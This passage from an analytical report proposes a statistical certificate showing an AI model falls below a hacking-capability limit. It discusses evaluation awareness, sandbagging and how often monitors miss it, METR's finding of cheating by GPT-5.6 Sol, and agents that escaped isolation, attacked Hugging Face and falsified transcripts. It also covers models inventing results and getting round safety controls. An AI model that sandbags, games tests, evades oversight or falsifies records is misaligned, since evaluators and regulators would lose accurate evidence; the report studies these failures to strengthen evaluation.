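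For models closer to the limit, the number of tasks matters more. With a factor of 2, the bound from the test has to be below 4 per cent. A model with a recorded success rate of 2 per cent would need about 300 tasks, and one at 3 per cent would need about 1,100. *CORE-RL* (2026) found the same rapid growth when certifying programs that control simulated robots.

How sure the certifier should be about the factor depends on how bad each error would be. By Kaur's rule, if clearing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the certifier should clear a model only if the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1 to 100. If the certifier takes the 3.9 per cent as given, it would have to be about 99 per cent sure that nobody could raise M's success rate more than 2.6-fold. A few results from other models cannot justify that much confidence.

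Existing guidance does not set the size of the margin. The European Union's code of practice, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), calls for elicitation that matches what potential misusers could do. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks, which is based on that code, includes "appropriate safety margins". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses putting more effort into elicitation than an attacker would, but describes this as probably too cautious and leaves the right amount as an open question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25 per cent for its account of later improvements, partly because the developer referred to a "safety buffer" without making clear what the buffer covered. If a regulator asks for a margin without setting its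 size, a developer in M's position can choose 2 instead of 3.

### Rates, odds and missing tools

Multiplying a success rate by a factor is crude because the result can exceed 100 per cent. Multiplying the odds, the number of successes for each failure, avoids this. A rate of 40 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.67. Tripling the odds gives 2, which is a rate of 67 per cent.

Applying the factor to the odds instead of the rate makes little difference for M, because rates and odds are almost the same when both are small. Doubling the odds gives 7.5 per cent and tripling them gives 10.8 per cent, so M still passes with a factor of 2 and fails with 3. The largest factor with which it passes rises only from 2.6 to 2.7. Evaluators who use odds also have to measure the gains in odds. For example, the 9.5-fold gain in success rate was a gain of nearly 11-fold in odds.

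Neither method describes how elicitation works. A new tool may unlock one type of task and do nothing for the others. Suppose 12 per cent of the networks in the pool use a login system that M could defeat with one particular tool. With that tool, M would exceed the limit whatever its success rate was before. Evaluators should therefore report which types of task M failed and where it got stuck, so that a reviewer can check whether a single obstacle caused many of the failures.

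### Setting the expiry date

The argument that a system is too weak to be dangerous has to remain true for as long as people use the system. *Safety Cases* (2024) includes this as a step in such an argument, because after release systems may learn or people may modify them.

If M's success rate doubles every four months as people invent better techniques, the time until 7.8 per cent reaches 10 per cent is:

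4 × log₂(10 ÷ 7.8) = 1.4 months, or about six weeks

The six weeks should start when the tests end. If the review takes a month, the certificate will be useful for only about two weeks.

The four-month doubling time is an assumption. AISI and METR measured doubling times for the length of task that successive models can complete, not for one model's success rate on a fixed set of tasks. If the doubling time were eight months, the certificate would last about 12 weeks.

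The certifier also has to avoid counting the same improvement twice. The factor of 2 covers techniques that exist at release, and the expiry date covers later ones. If the certifier had no reason to think existing techniques could improve on the evaluators' result, the calculation could start from 3.9 per cent and the certificate would last more than five months.

An expiry date works only if someone can withdraw the model. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, point out that a developer can't effectively take a model offline once people have copied it. If M were available for download, the certificate would have to last for as long as people were likely to use the copies. With a doubling time of four months, M would not qualify for a one-year certificate.

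### The certificate

Goemans and colleagues describe how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They divide the main claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each, and list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose requiring developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justification is inadequate.

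M's certificate could follow both proposals by putting an assumption beside every line. The right-hand column contains the questions for a reviewer.

| The certificate | Assumption | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim:** M completes fewer than 10% of the named class of break-in tasks without human help. | The class covers the break-ins that the regulator wants to prevent. | Could M do the same harm in a way that the class leaves out? |
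| **System:** version 1.0 of M, with the listed tools and settings. | Customers will use the same version with similar tools. | What can customers add or change? |
| **Decision rule:** the certifier presumes that M is above the limit and clears it only if the final figure is under 10%. | Nobody chose the rule to suit the results. | Who set the limit and the factor, and when? |
| **Test:** 2 recorded successes in 200 attempts, so the rate is below 3.1% at 95% confidence. | The attempts are independent and the pool represents the class. | How many of the tasks share a design? Did anyone discard or repeat an attempt? |
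| **Missed successes:** the program recorded 320 of 400 known successes, which raises the bound to 3.9%. | The program misses M's successes no more often. | Who decided which successes were genuine? Has anyone read the records of M's failures? |
| **Elicitation:** a factor of 2 raises the figure to 7.8%. | Nobody can more than double M's success rate with existing techniques. | Which measurements support 2? How much did the best attempt to improve M achieve? |
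| **Expiry:** six weeks after the last test, or earlier if the version or tools change. | New techniques double the rate no faster than every four months. | How quickly did earlier models improve after release? Who can withdraw M? |

### Answering the reviewer's questions

On the first line, Barnett and Thiergart explain that failing the test tasks is reassuring only if causing the harm requires the ability to do them. They think developers might justify this for human attackers, whose methods evaluators can study. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI acting on its own, which might use methods that no person would. M's rule concerns tasks done without human help, so it falls under this harder case.

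Goemans and colleagues propose monitoring for unfamiliar attacks after release, with written procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline. They note that harm could spread before anyone reacts, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A reviewer should therefore find out who has authority to withdraw M and whether that person's pay depends on its sales.

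If M's customers will use a scaffold that the evaluators did not, the reviewer should ask for new tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that safety benchmark scores from testing models directly did not carry over to models inside a scaffold.

The reviewer also needs to know how many attempts the claim covers. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published test in which two Google models each failed all ten attempts at each of four steps in a long task. From those results, it calculates how many attempts at individual steps a model could make while keeping its chance of finishing the whole task below 1 per cent. The limit is 169 if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only ten if the model keeps its progress, because it then does not have to pass all four steps in a row. Both limits assume that no step is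 easier in real use than in the test, which the reviewer cannot check from the test alone.

M's certificate bounds the success rate only for a single attempt at a whole task, so the regulator should have accounted for saved progress and repeated attempts when setting the limit.

The certificate should always print the 3.9 per cent and the factor of 2 separately, because the last doubling is a judgement and the resulting 7.8 per cent looks like a measurement. A reader who thinks the factor should be 3 can then see that M fails. Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical limits on risk for a similar reason, since connecting test scores to such a limit would suggest more rigour than anyone can yet achieve. That concern applies less here, because the rule limits success on named tasks, not risk.

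A developer could fill in every line and still not have shown that the evidence supports the claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about documentation checklists in general. It recommends independent assessment when the consequences are severe, the assumptions are disputed, or an institution's incentives could undermine a credible review. All three conditions apply to M. If the factor of 2 is based only on results from other models, an independent reviewer should refuse to sign until someone has measured how much M's performance improves with better elicitation.

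## When the system under test can recognise the test

M's certificate lists seven assumptions, but it also depends on an eighth, that the system under test behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. All the methods borrowed so far make this assumption. It is reasonable for well water and beams, because the water's arsenic content and the beam's strength don't depend on whether anyone is measuring them. It may not hold for an AI model, which reads the task it receives and may find clues there that the task is a test.

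Suppose M could complete 30 per cent of the break-in tasks, but recognised 95 per cent of them as tests and deliberately failed those. It would complete 1.5 per cent of all the tasks, or about three in 200, which is close to its recorded two in 200. Testing M on 10,000 tasks would give the evaluators a more precise estimate of the 1.5 per cent, but would not reveal that M could complete 30 per cent. The known positive would not expose the problem either, because the evaluators trained it to succeed.

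In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien calls a model's ability to detect that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". He reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, have shown that leading models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability. Recognising a test doesn't by itself make a model's score too low; most students know when they are sitting an exam, and try harder because of it.

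### Why a failure proves less than a success

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that behavioural tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, have had poor tools or have held back. Successes can also mislead, but evaluators can use blanks to find out how often.

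They add that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best possible elicitation. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a common type of memory flaw in a set of security tests. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The rise from 5 to 71 per cent is 14-fold, larger than any of the elicitation gains described earlier.

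When the danger is misuse by people, evaluators don't have to find everything a model can do, only everything attackers could get it to do. This is a good reply, and Barnett and Thiergart accept it in principle. Evaluators may also have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or the ability to retrain it. But they lose those advantages if attackers steal or download the model, and they may never match the resources of a hostile government. The reply fails for an AI system that acts on its own, because the system may be better at using its abilities than evaluators are at drawing them out.

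Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves for a simplified mathematical model of testing that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot show that a system lacks an ability unless the system cooperates. The proof concerns what is possible, and Mahran acknowledges that it does not show that any system will deliberately fail a test.

Negative results still have some value under this argument, but the 95 per cent confidence in M's certificate applies only to what M did in the tests. Someone has to supply separate evidence that M was not holding back. How strong this evidence needs to be depends on how often models recognise tests and underperform on them.

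### What Anthropic has found in its own models

Anthropic took both possibilities seriously in its Risk Report of August 2026. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company found that its models recognised tests in some scenarios and changed their behaviour, and said they may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model might underperform because a person told it to or because it was reluctant to behave dishonestly. It might also do so to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

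Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a search for sandbagging. Anthropic randomly sampled 500 transcripts (records of test runs) from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cyber tests. Another AI model rated each transcript for signs of sandbagging, and none scored more than 1 out of 10. One transcript scored higher for general strangeness, but only because the model's output had become gibberish.

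If we pool the two samples, the rule for a run of failures puts the share of transcripts with sandbagging below 0.4 per cent. That figure covers only sandbagging the grader would notice, and Anthropic gives no detection rate with the result. A chemist would call this a non-detect from a test with an unknown detection limit.

Mahran describes an experiment by Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) that measured a detection rate. A monitor read the reasoning and answers of models that were underperforming on purpose. It missed 2 to 6 per cent of successful attempts when the models didn't know about the monitor, and 16 to 36 per cent when they did. Anthropic uses a different grader and different models, so its miss rate could be higher or lower. But the experiment shows that evaluators can measure the rate, and that it can rise several-fold when a model knows it is being checked for sandbagging.

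The blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 4.6* that such checks rely on a model mentioning its intentions in reasoning that people can read. Anthropic had checked 1,000 transcripts for that earlier model. According to thezvi, the company holds that a model might not mention sandbagging every time, but would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it.

The work on Mythos 5.1 gives the objection some support. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, and had another AI model look for differences between those sentences and what the model wrote. In some transcripts, the translations described the situation as a test although the model never wrote that it was one. Another transcript was a conversation, simulated over many months, with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but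 the translations repeatedly described it as a graded exercise. The model's written reasoning briefly considered whether the scenario was a role-play or a test of its consistency, but only much later. The model mentioned tests in its writing about as often as earlier models did, so counting those mentions would have missed the cases that appeared only in the translations.

The transcripts can't show how common unspoken awareness is, because Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning and most came from an early version of the model. The findings also did not include sandbagging. In the cases that Anthropic calls "knowingly failing" an evaluation, the translations described a test, and the model still took an unauthorised action or complied with a request it should have refused. A model that behaves worse in tests because it takes them for fiction will cause false alarms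 rather than false clearances.

Even measures of openly stated test awareness can disagree. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that, by one measure, the model mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors did, while another measure suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the second measure was wrong.

Anthropic argued in an August report that a model's awareness that it is being tested only partly undermines assessments of how it behaves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of that report, thezvi replies that awareness undermines these assessments much more if the model is in fact dangerous. A certifier should care most about this case, because the false clearance rate depends on systems above the limit, and those may be the best at recognising tests.

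In an outside review of Anthropic's earlier risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. It agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misconduct was very low but not negligible, and it suspected that some troubling behaviours had gone undetected.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Models can also make a test hard to interpret by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR had this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

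The result depends on what METR does with the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a regulator had set the limit at 60 hours, the whole interval under METR's usual rule would be below it, while the other two estimates would be above it. Chemists make a similar choice when they replace non-detects with zero, delete them or replace them with the full detection limit. But a chemist at least knows that the missing value is between zero and the detection limit.

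None of the three ways of handling cheating runs can establish whether the capability is below the limit. When a model cheats, evaluators don't learn whether it could have done the task properly. Counting the run as a failure may therefore underestimate the model, while counting it as a success equates finding a loophole with the skill the task was meant to measure. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the figures robust, and the two higher figures are far beyond the 16 hours that its tasks can reliably measure.

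METR still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading systems and would not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, so the conclusion is only as reliable as that evidence. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of this review, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

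Evaluators can repair some of the damage by fixing the bugs and repeating the tasks. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might help. But if the limit is on hacking, evaluators should also report the cheating, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is a form of hacking.

METR was reassured that the model's misconduct was fairly easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But it said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A certifier could not determine from test results alone whether a model with a cleaner record was behaving better or hiding its misconduct.

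### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the attack on Hugging Face in July. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying messages and transcripts. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Unintended faults made some tasks impossible.

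About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers.

The agents were partly wrong about the scorer. They acted on the belief that it would check how they had obtained each answer, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented that check. A model's behaviour in a test can therefore depend on its beliefs about the scoring rules, even when they are wrong. To interpret a score, evaluators may need to look for signs of such beliefs in the model's reasoning.

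The agents were trying to get high scores, so this was not sandbagging. Kumari points out that OpenAI's disclosure does not explicitly conclude that the models recognised they were in a test. But agents that discussed a scorer at such length had evidently worked out that something would grade their work.

METR also found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. This matters for M's certificate because the reviewer planned to have experts read the records of M's failures. Evaluators need to keep those records where the system under test cannot alter them. However, METR's data lacked some activity, and its researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

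### Cars that recognised emissions tests

Some products behaved differently in tests before modern AI existed. In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled claims by the US government that their engines kept emissions low in the official test but not on the highway. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise a laboratory test and reduce emissions during it. According to the EPA, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

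Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit. The third car, from another manufacturer, generally complied, so the instruments were unlikely to be at fault.

The European Union had already been preparing on-road tests, and from 2017 it required new types of car to pass them as well as the laboratory test. The regulators allowed higher emissions on the road because traffic, weather and hills vary, and portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. On the road, a car could at first emit 2.1 times as much (168 milligrams), partly to give manufacturers time to redesign their engines. The multiple fell to 1.43 (114 milligrams)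 from 2020 and to 1.1 (88 milligrams) for new types from 2023, as the regulators reduced their allowance for measurement error.

An AI regulator could likewise publish the size of the measurement error and reduce the allowance for it as measurement improves. But the allowance for cars favours the manufacturer, because it raises the level at which a car passes. Nuclear engineers lower the passing level instead, and a regulator who presumes that a system is above the limit should do the same.

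Evaluators could also copy the comparison between the laboratory and the road by giving a model two sets of tasks of equal difficulty, one obviously artificial and the other closely based on real work. If the model did much better on the realistic set, they would have reason to suspect that it was recognising the artificial one and holding back.

But comparing test results with real use is harder for AI. A car produces exhaust on every journey, so anyone with the right instruments can measure it. M may never try to break into a network in ordinary use, and evaluators can't have it attack a real hospital to find out whether it could. Engineers can also measure a portable instrument's error by comparing it with a laboratory instrument on the same car, but nobody has an independent measurement of M's true ability to compare with a test result.

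Volkswagen's software was also easier to inspect, because people had written it deliberately and investigators could find the code. In 2017, academics examined about 900 versions of engine software and found suspected code of this kind in more than 400. A neural network has no equivalent passage of code to look for. A law can forbid developers to train a model to recognise tests, but a model might learn to do so without anyone intending it.

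### What the remedies can detect

More realistic tests should be harder to recognise. Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company and runs them on realistic computer systems, according to Kumari. But the company says its measures of awareness are imperfect, so it cannot be sure how well this works. Its researchers have also selected transcripts in which the model never mentioned a test, which Anthropic describes as far from enough.

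Realistic tests can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. This test was separate from Anthropic's own misconfigured evaluations.

Monitoring a model after release is closer to testing a car on the road, and Anthropic plans to use it as a separate source of evidence. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, the company's monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging, but it found the model getting around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs checked. Monitoring can reveal an ability only if the model uses it, so it can show that a clearance was wrong but gives little support for a certificate.

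Further training has better evidence behind it. Mahran cites experiments on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training them on a few examples of the task recovered the ability. In other experiments, adding random noise to a model's internal numbers exposed sandbagging by raising the model's score. The password-locked models are the kind of known positives a certifier needs, but a model that learned to hold back by itself might do so in ways that are harder to undo.

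*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out another limit. The method cannot draw out an ability to do something that no person knows how to do, because evaluators would have no examples to train the model on. It suits M's tasks better, because professionals can complete them. Evaluators could train M on a few dozen worked examples and test it on new tasks, then do the same with a similar model as the blank. If M's success rate rose from 1 to 30 per cent while the blank stayed near 1 per cent, M probably had most of the ability already. If both stayed near 1 per cent, a hidden ability would be less likely, provided the same training had revealed hidden abilities in models known to have them.

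Inspecting a model's internal activity can reveal things the model does not write down. In one case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote that a new strategy for a computer game had won in its test runs. Anthropic's translation tool indicated that the model had never run the game and was inventing the result. This was correct, because the model could not run code in that session. But a few correct readings do not show how often the tool misses something, and Anthropic had not selected these transcripts at random. Until researchers have tried such a tool on many models with known hidden abilities, a reading that finds nothing hidden cannot support much confidence.

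M's certificate therefore needs an eighth line stating the assumption that M did not hold back. Beside it, the evaluators should list their checks and how often each one caught a model that was known to be holding back. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that M is hiding an ability above the limit. If M passes a check that misses a third of such models and never flags an honest one, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. By the earlier rule, a certifier who thinks clearing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one needs it to be no more than about 1 per cent. Two more equally good checks would bring it down to 0.4 per cent, but only if each caught two-thirds of the models that the earlier checks missed. Three graders that all read the same written reasoning would probably miss the same models.

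## When capability has no fixed scale and keeps changing

Even if M never holds back, its certificate may mean less than a chemist's. The borrowed methods also assume that it makes sense to divide the measured quantity by a number, that the quantity belongs to the object being tested, that laboratories have standards to check themselves against, and that the object does not change after the test. None of these assumptions holds perfectly in the older fields either, and the workarounds used there suggest ways to handle the same problems in AI.

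### Dividing a capability by ten

A toxicologist who divides 5 milligrams by 10 gets a tenth as much of the chemical, whatever units she uses, because zero milligrams means none. Dividing a temperature in Celsius gives a result that depends on the units, because 0 °C doesn't mean no heat. Half of 20 °C is 10 °C, but 20 °C is also 68 °F, and half of that is 34 °F, or about 1 °C. The psychologist S. S. Stevens called scales like milligrams ratio scales and scales like Celsius interval scales. Differences are meaningful on an interval scale, but ratios are not. On an ordinal scale, such as a ranking, only the order is meaningful.

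Measures of overall AI capability are often interval scales at best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains how to build one from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. A statistician then finds the values that best fit the published scores:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Only the difference between C and D affects the score, so adding 100 to every C and D would fit the data equally well. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this kind of score as its example of an interval scale. The widely used Epoch Capabilities Index sets the model GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). Dividing that by a safety factor of 10 gives 15. If the index had set GPT-5 at 50 and kept the same units, dividing by 10 would give 5, which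 is 105 on the actual index. The result of applying a safety factor therefore depends on where the scale puts its zero. By contrast, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar scale to adjust AI prices for quality, says that its zero and units are arbitrary and do not affect its price index.

A certifier could instead subtract a margin, such as 8 points on the Epoch index, which is about the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. By the formula, a model 8 points below a limit has odds of success e^(8α) times lower than a model at the limit, where α is the benchmark's slope. The odds are 2.2 times lower if the slope is 0.1 and 11 times lower if it is 0.3, so the same margin protects much better on some benchmarks than on others.

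A success rate does have a true zero, which is why M's certificate could multiply that rate. But the rate depends on which tasks are in the pool. If M completed 20 of 200 tasks and someone added 800 that no model can do, its rate would fall from 10 to 2 per cent, although M would be no less dangerous.

The choice of scale also affects how fast AI seems to improve. ARC-AGI-3, made by the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives scores of 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software.

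| | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 7.4 | 54.9 |
| Gain as a ratio of scores | 19.5-fold | 8.0-fold |
| Gain as a ratio of odds | 21-fold | 20-fold |

Progress sped up when measured in points, slowed down as a ratio and stayed about the same in odds. The benchmark also rewards players for using few moves, so the score isn't purely a success rate.

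Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero, so a tenth of a 16-hour horizon is 96 minutes. But the hours measure how long people take to complete tasks, and nobody has shown that a model with a tenth of the horizon can do a tenth of the harm. Toxicologists don't know that a tenth of a dose does a tenth of the harm either, but they can require that people receive only a tenth of the dose. A regulator has no equivalent way to reduce a model's capability.

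A limit that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, as Aguirre's does, has no natural unit. Suppose evaluators score each property from 0 to 10 and multiply the three scores. A system with 9, 9 and 2 gets 162, less than the 216 of a system with 6, 6 and 6. If the scales ran from 10 to 20 instead, the first system would get 4,332 and the second 4,096, which reverses their order. Aguirre avoids this reversal by counting how many of the three properties are strong, which requires only a yes or a no for each. However, this count doesn't distinguish a system that narrowly misses all three thresholds from one that falls far below them.

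Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposes a ratio scale. Each task shows the start of a sequence, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", and asks how it continues. The rule could be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A task's difficulty score is the number of bits of information in the simplest known rule, given the start of the sequence, plus an allowance for the work of applying the rule. A small language model is used to measure the information. Each extra bit doubles the search for the answer, so evaluators can estimate how hard a task is before any model has solved it. Across twelve models, success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

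Bits have a true zero, so a limit in bits can be divided by a safety factor, but a factor of 10 would be enormous. Lowering the limit from 40 bits to 4 shrinks the search from about a trillion steps to 16, so subtracting a few bits would be more sensible. The figures also depend on which language model is used to measure them, and continuing a sequence is very different from breaking into a network.

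When capability has no fixed scale, it is probably best to measure it in units taken from the harm, such as time saved. In a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The first figure is 1.8 times the second, and the ratio would be the same in hours. The graders also scored feasibility out of 10, and no report got more than 3, but a 6 need not be twice as feasible as a 3. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes these results and asks what higher number would have crossed Anthropic's threshold, which a certifier would need to know for even a good scale to be of much use.

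### One model, two scores

Other substances in a water sample, such as salt, can weaken the signal from arsenic without changing how much arsenic is there. Chemists check for this by adding a known amount of arsenic and measuring again. Suppose a sample reads 6 micrograms per litre, and after the chemist adds enough arsenic to raise the concentration by 5, it reads 10. The instrument registered only 4 of the 5, or 80 per cent, so the original concentration was 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 micrograms per litre.

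The software around an AI model can change its capability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model with two software harnesses. The Standard harness is the same minimal software for every developer's models, and a model retains only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. The best scores, published on the same day, were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

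| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If a regulator set a limit of 80 per cent, Astra would be below it at every setting with one scaffold and above it at every setting with the other.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings in its own products. This is reasonable, but OpenAI wanted to show that its model was good. A developer trying to show that a model is below a limit would have the opposite incentive, and might prefer the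 software that discards reasoning and old messages.

ARC Prize defends the use of both scaffolds, because one compares models on equal terms and the other shows what a model can do with its developer's features. Problems arise when people compare a score from one scaffold with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard scaffold.

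Academic papers often omit the information a reader would need to notice this. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2 per cent of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. About half of the abstracts they audited drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

Evaluators could try the chemist's correction by running a known positive with each scaffold. The correction works for arsenic because the salt weakens the signals from the added and original arsenic equally. But a scaffold may not lower two models' scores equally. Even for Astra alone, changing the scaffold multiplied the score by 1.6 at maximum effort and by 5.6 at low effort.

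Nuclear engineers offer a better example. Because k depends on the water around the uranium, they certify the whole arrangement rather than the uranium alone. An AI certifier should likewise test the system with the most favourable scaffold that customers could credibly obtain. For a claim that Astra is below a limit on these games, the relevant score is therefore 99.9 per cent. The weakness of this approach is that new scaffolds appear all the time, whereas engineers can list the materials likely to surround a tank.

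### Standards for checking the test

Chemists can buy certified reference materials, such as bottles of water with a stated arsenic concentration and uncertainty. The supplier makes a large, uniform batch, checks that it stays stable and often measures it by more than one method. If the certified concentration is 8.0 micrograms per litre and a laboratory measures 6.4, the laboratory knows its method is detecting only 80 per cent of the arsenic. Laboratories on different continents can compare their results using the same batch.

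An AI model file would be a better reference than a physical sample in one respect, because every copy is identical and none decays. But nobody knows what amount of hacking ability to assign to it, since the measured amount depends on the tasks and the scaffold. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a guide from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls the science of measurement in AI safety "relatively immature". Evaluators have no agreed standard for comparing their known positives.

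People are the most obvious alternative reference. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) compares such reference points to the freezing and boiling points of water. But people vary much more than boiling water does, and tasks that are hard for people may be easy for AI, or the reverse. ARC Prize says people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, while OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a different set of the games, which is above the estimate for the average tester but well below a perfect score. The bill from Sanders and Casar covers systems that match human performance, so a certifier would have to decide which people to compare them with.

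Some older measurements also measure a quantity that is defined by the test itself. Engineers measure the hardness of metal by pressing a hard point into it with a fixed force and examining the dent. The resulting number is meaningless without the procedure, but suppliers can still sell blocks of certified hardness because everyone has agreed to use the same procedure.

AI evaluators could do the same with a frozen model that anyone can download. Suppose ten laboratories test it using the same procedure, and nine get success rates between 28 and 32 per cent while the tenth gets 19. The tenth has probably made a mistake, which it should find before it certifies anything. Shared procedures are beginning to appear. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from an international network, takes outside evaluators through choosing tests, writing a protocol and experimenting with elicitation. However, laboratories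 can agree closely on a score that is a poor measure of hacking ability.

### Whether a test measures what it is named for

Psychologists call this question construct validity. For example, solving a sudoku quickly is a poor measure of intelligence, as Bean, Hafner and colleagues note in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*. Their review of more than 400 AI benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), found that about half of the papers did not clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure. It recommends defining the ability, measuring only that ability, choosing representative tasks and analysing the errors.

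Chemists have the problem too. Fish often contains a lot of arsenic, but mostly in a form that does little harm, so an accurate measurement of total arsenic can be a poor measure of danger. In an example Batalis gives from cell biology, a paper claims that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it, but the cells could instead be breaking the protein down faster. Chemists and biologists can usually settle such questions with a more specific test, but AI evaluators often can't, because they have no agreed account of what hacking ability consists of.

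Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives advice on testing how likely a model is to cause harm. It distinguishes these tests from tests of capability, but some of the advice applies to both. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people who need support. Anthropic also warned that scores can change with the order of the answers or between multiple-choice and open questions. If a hacking score changed for such a reason, a certifier would know that the test was measuring something besides hacking.

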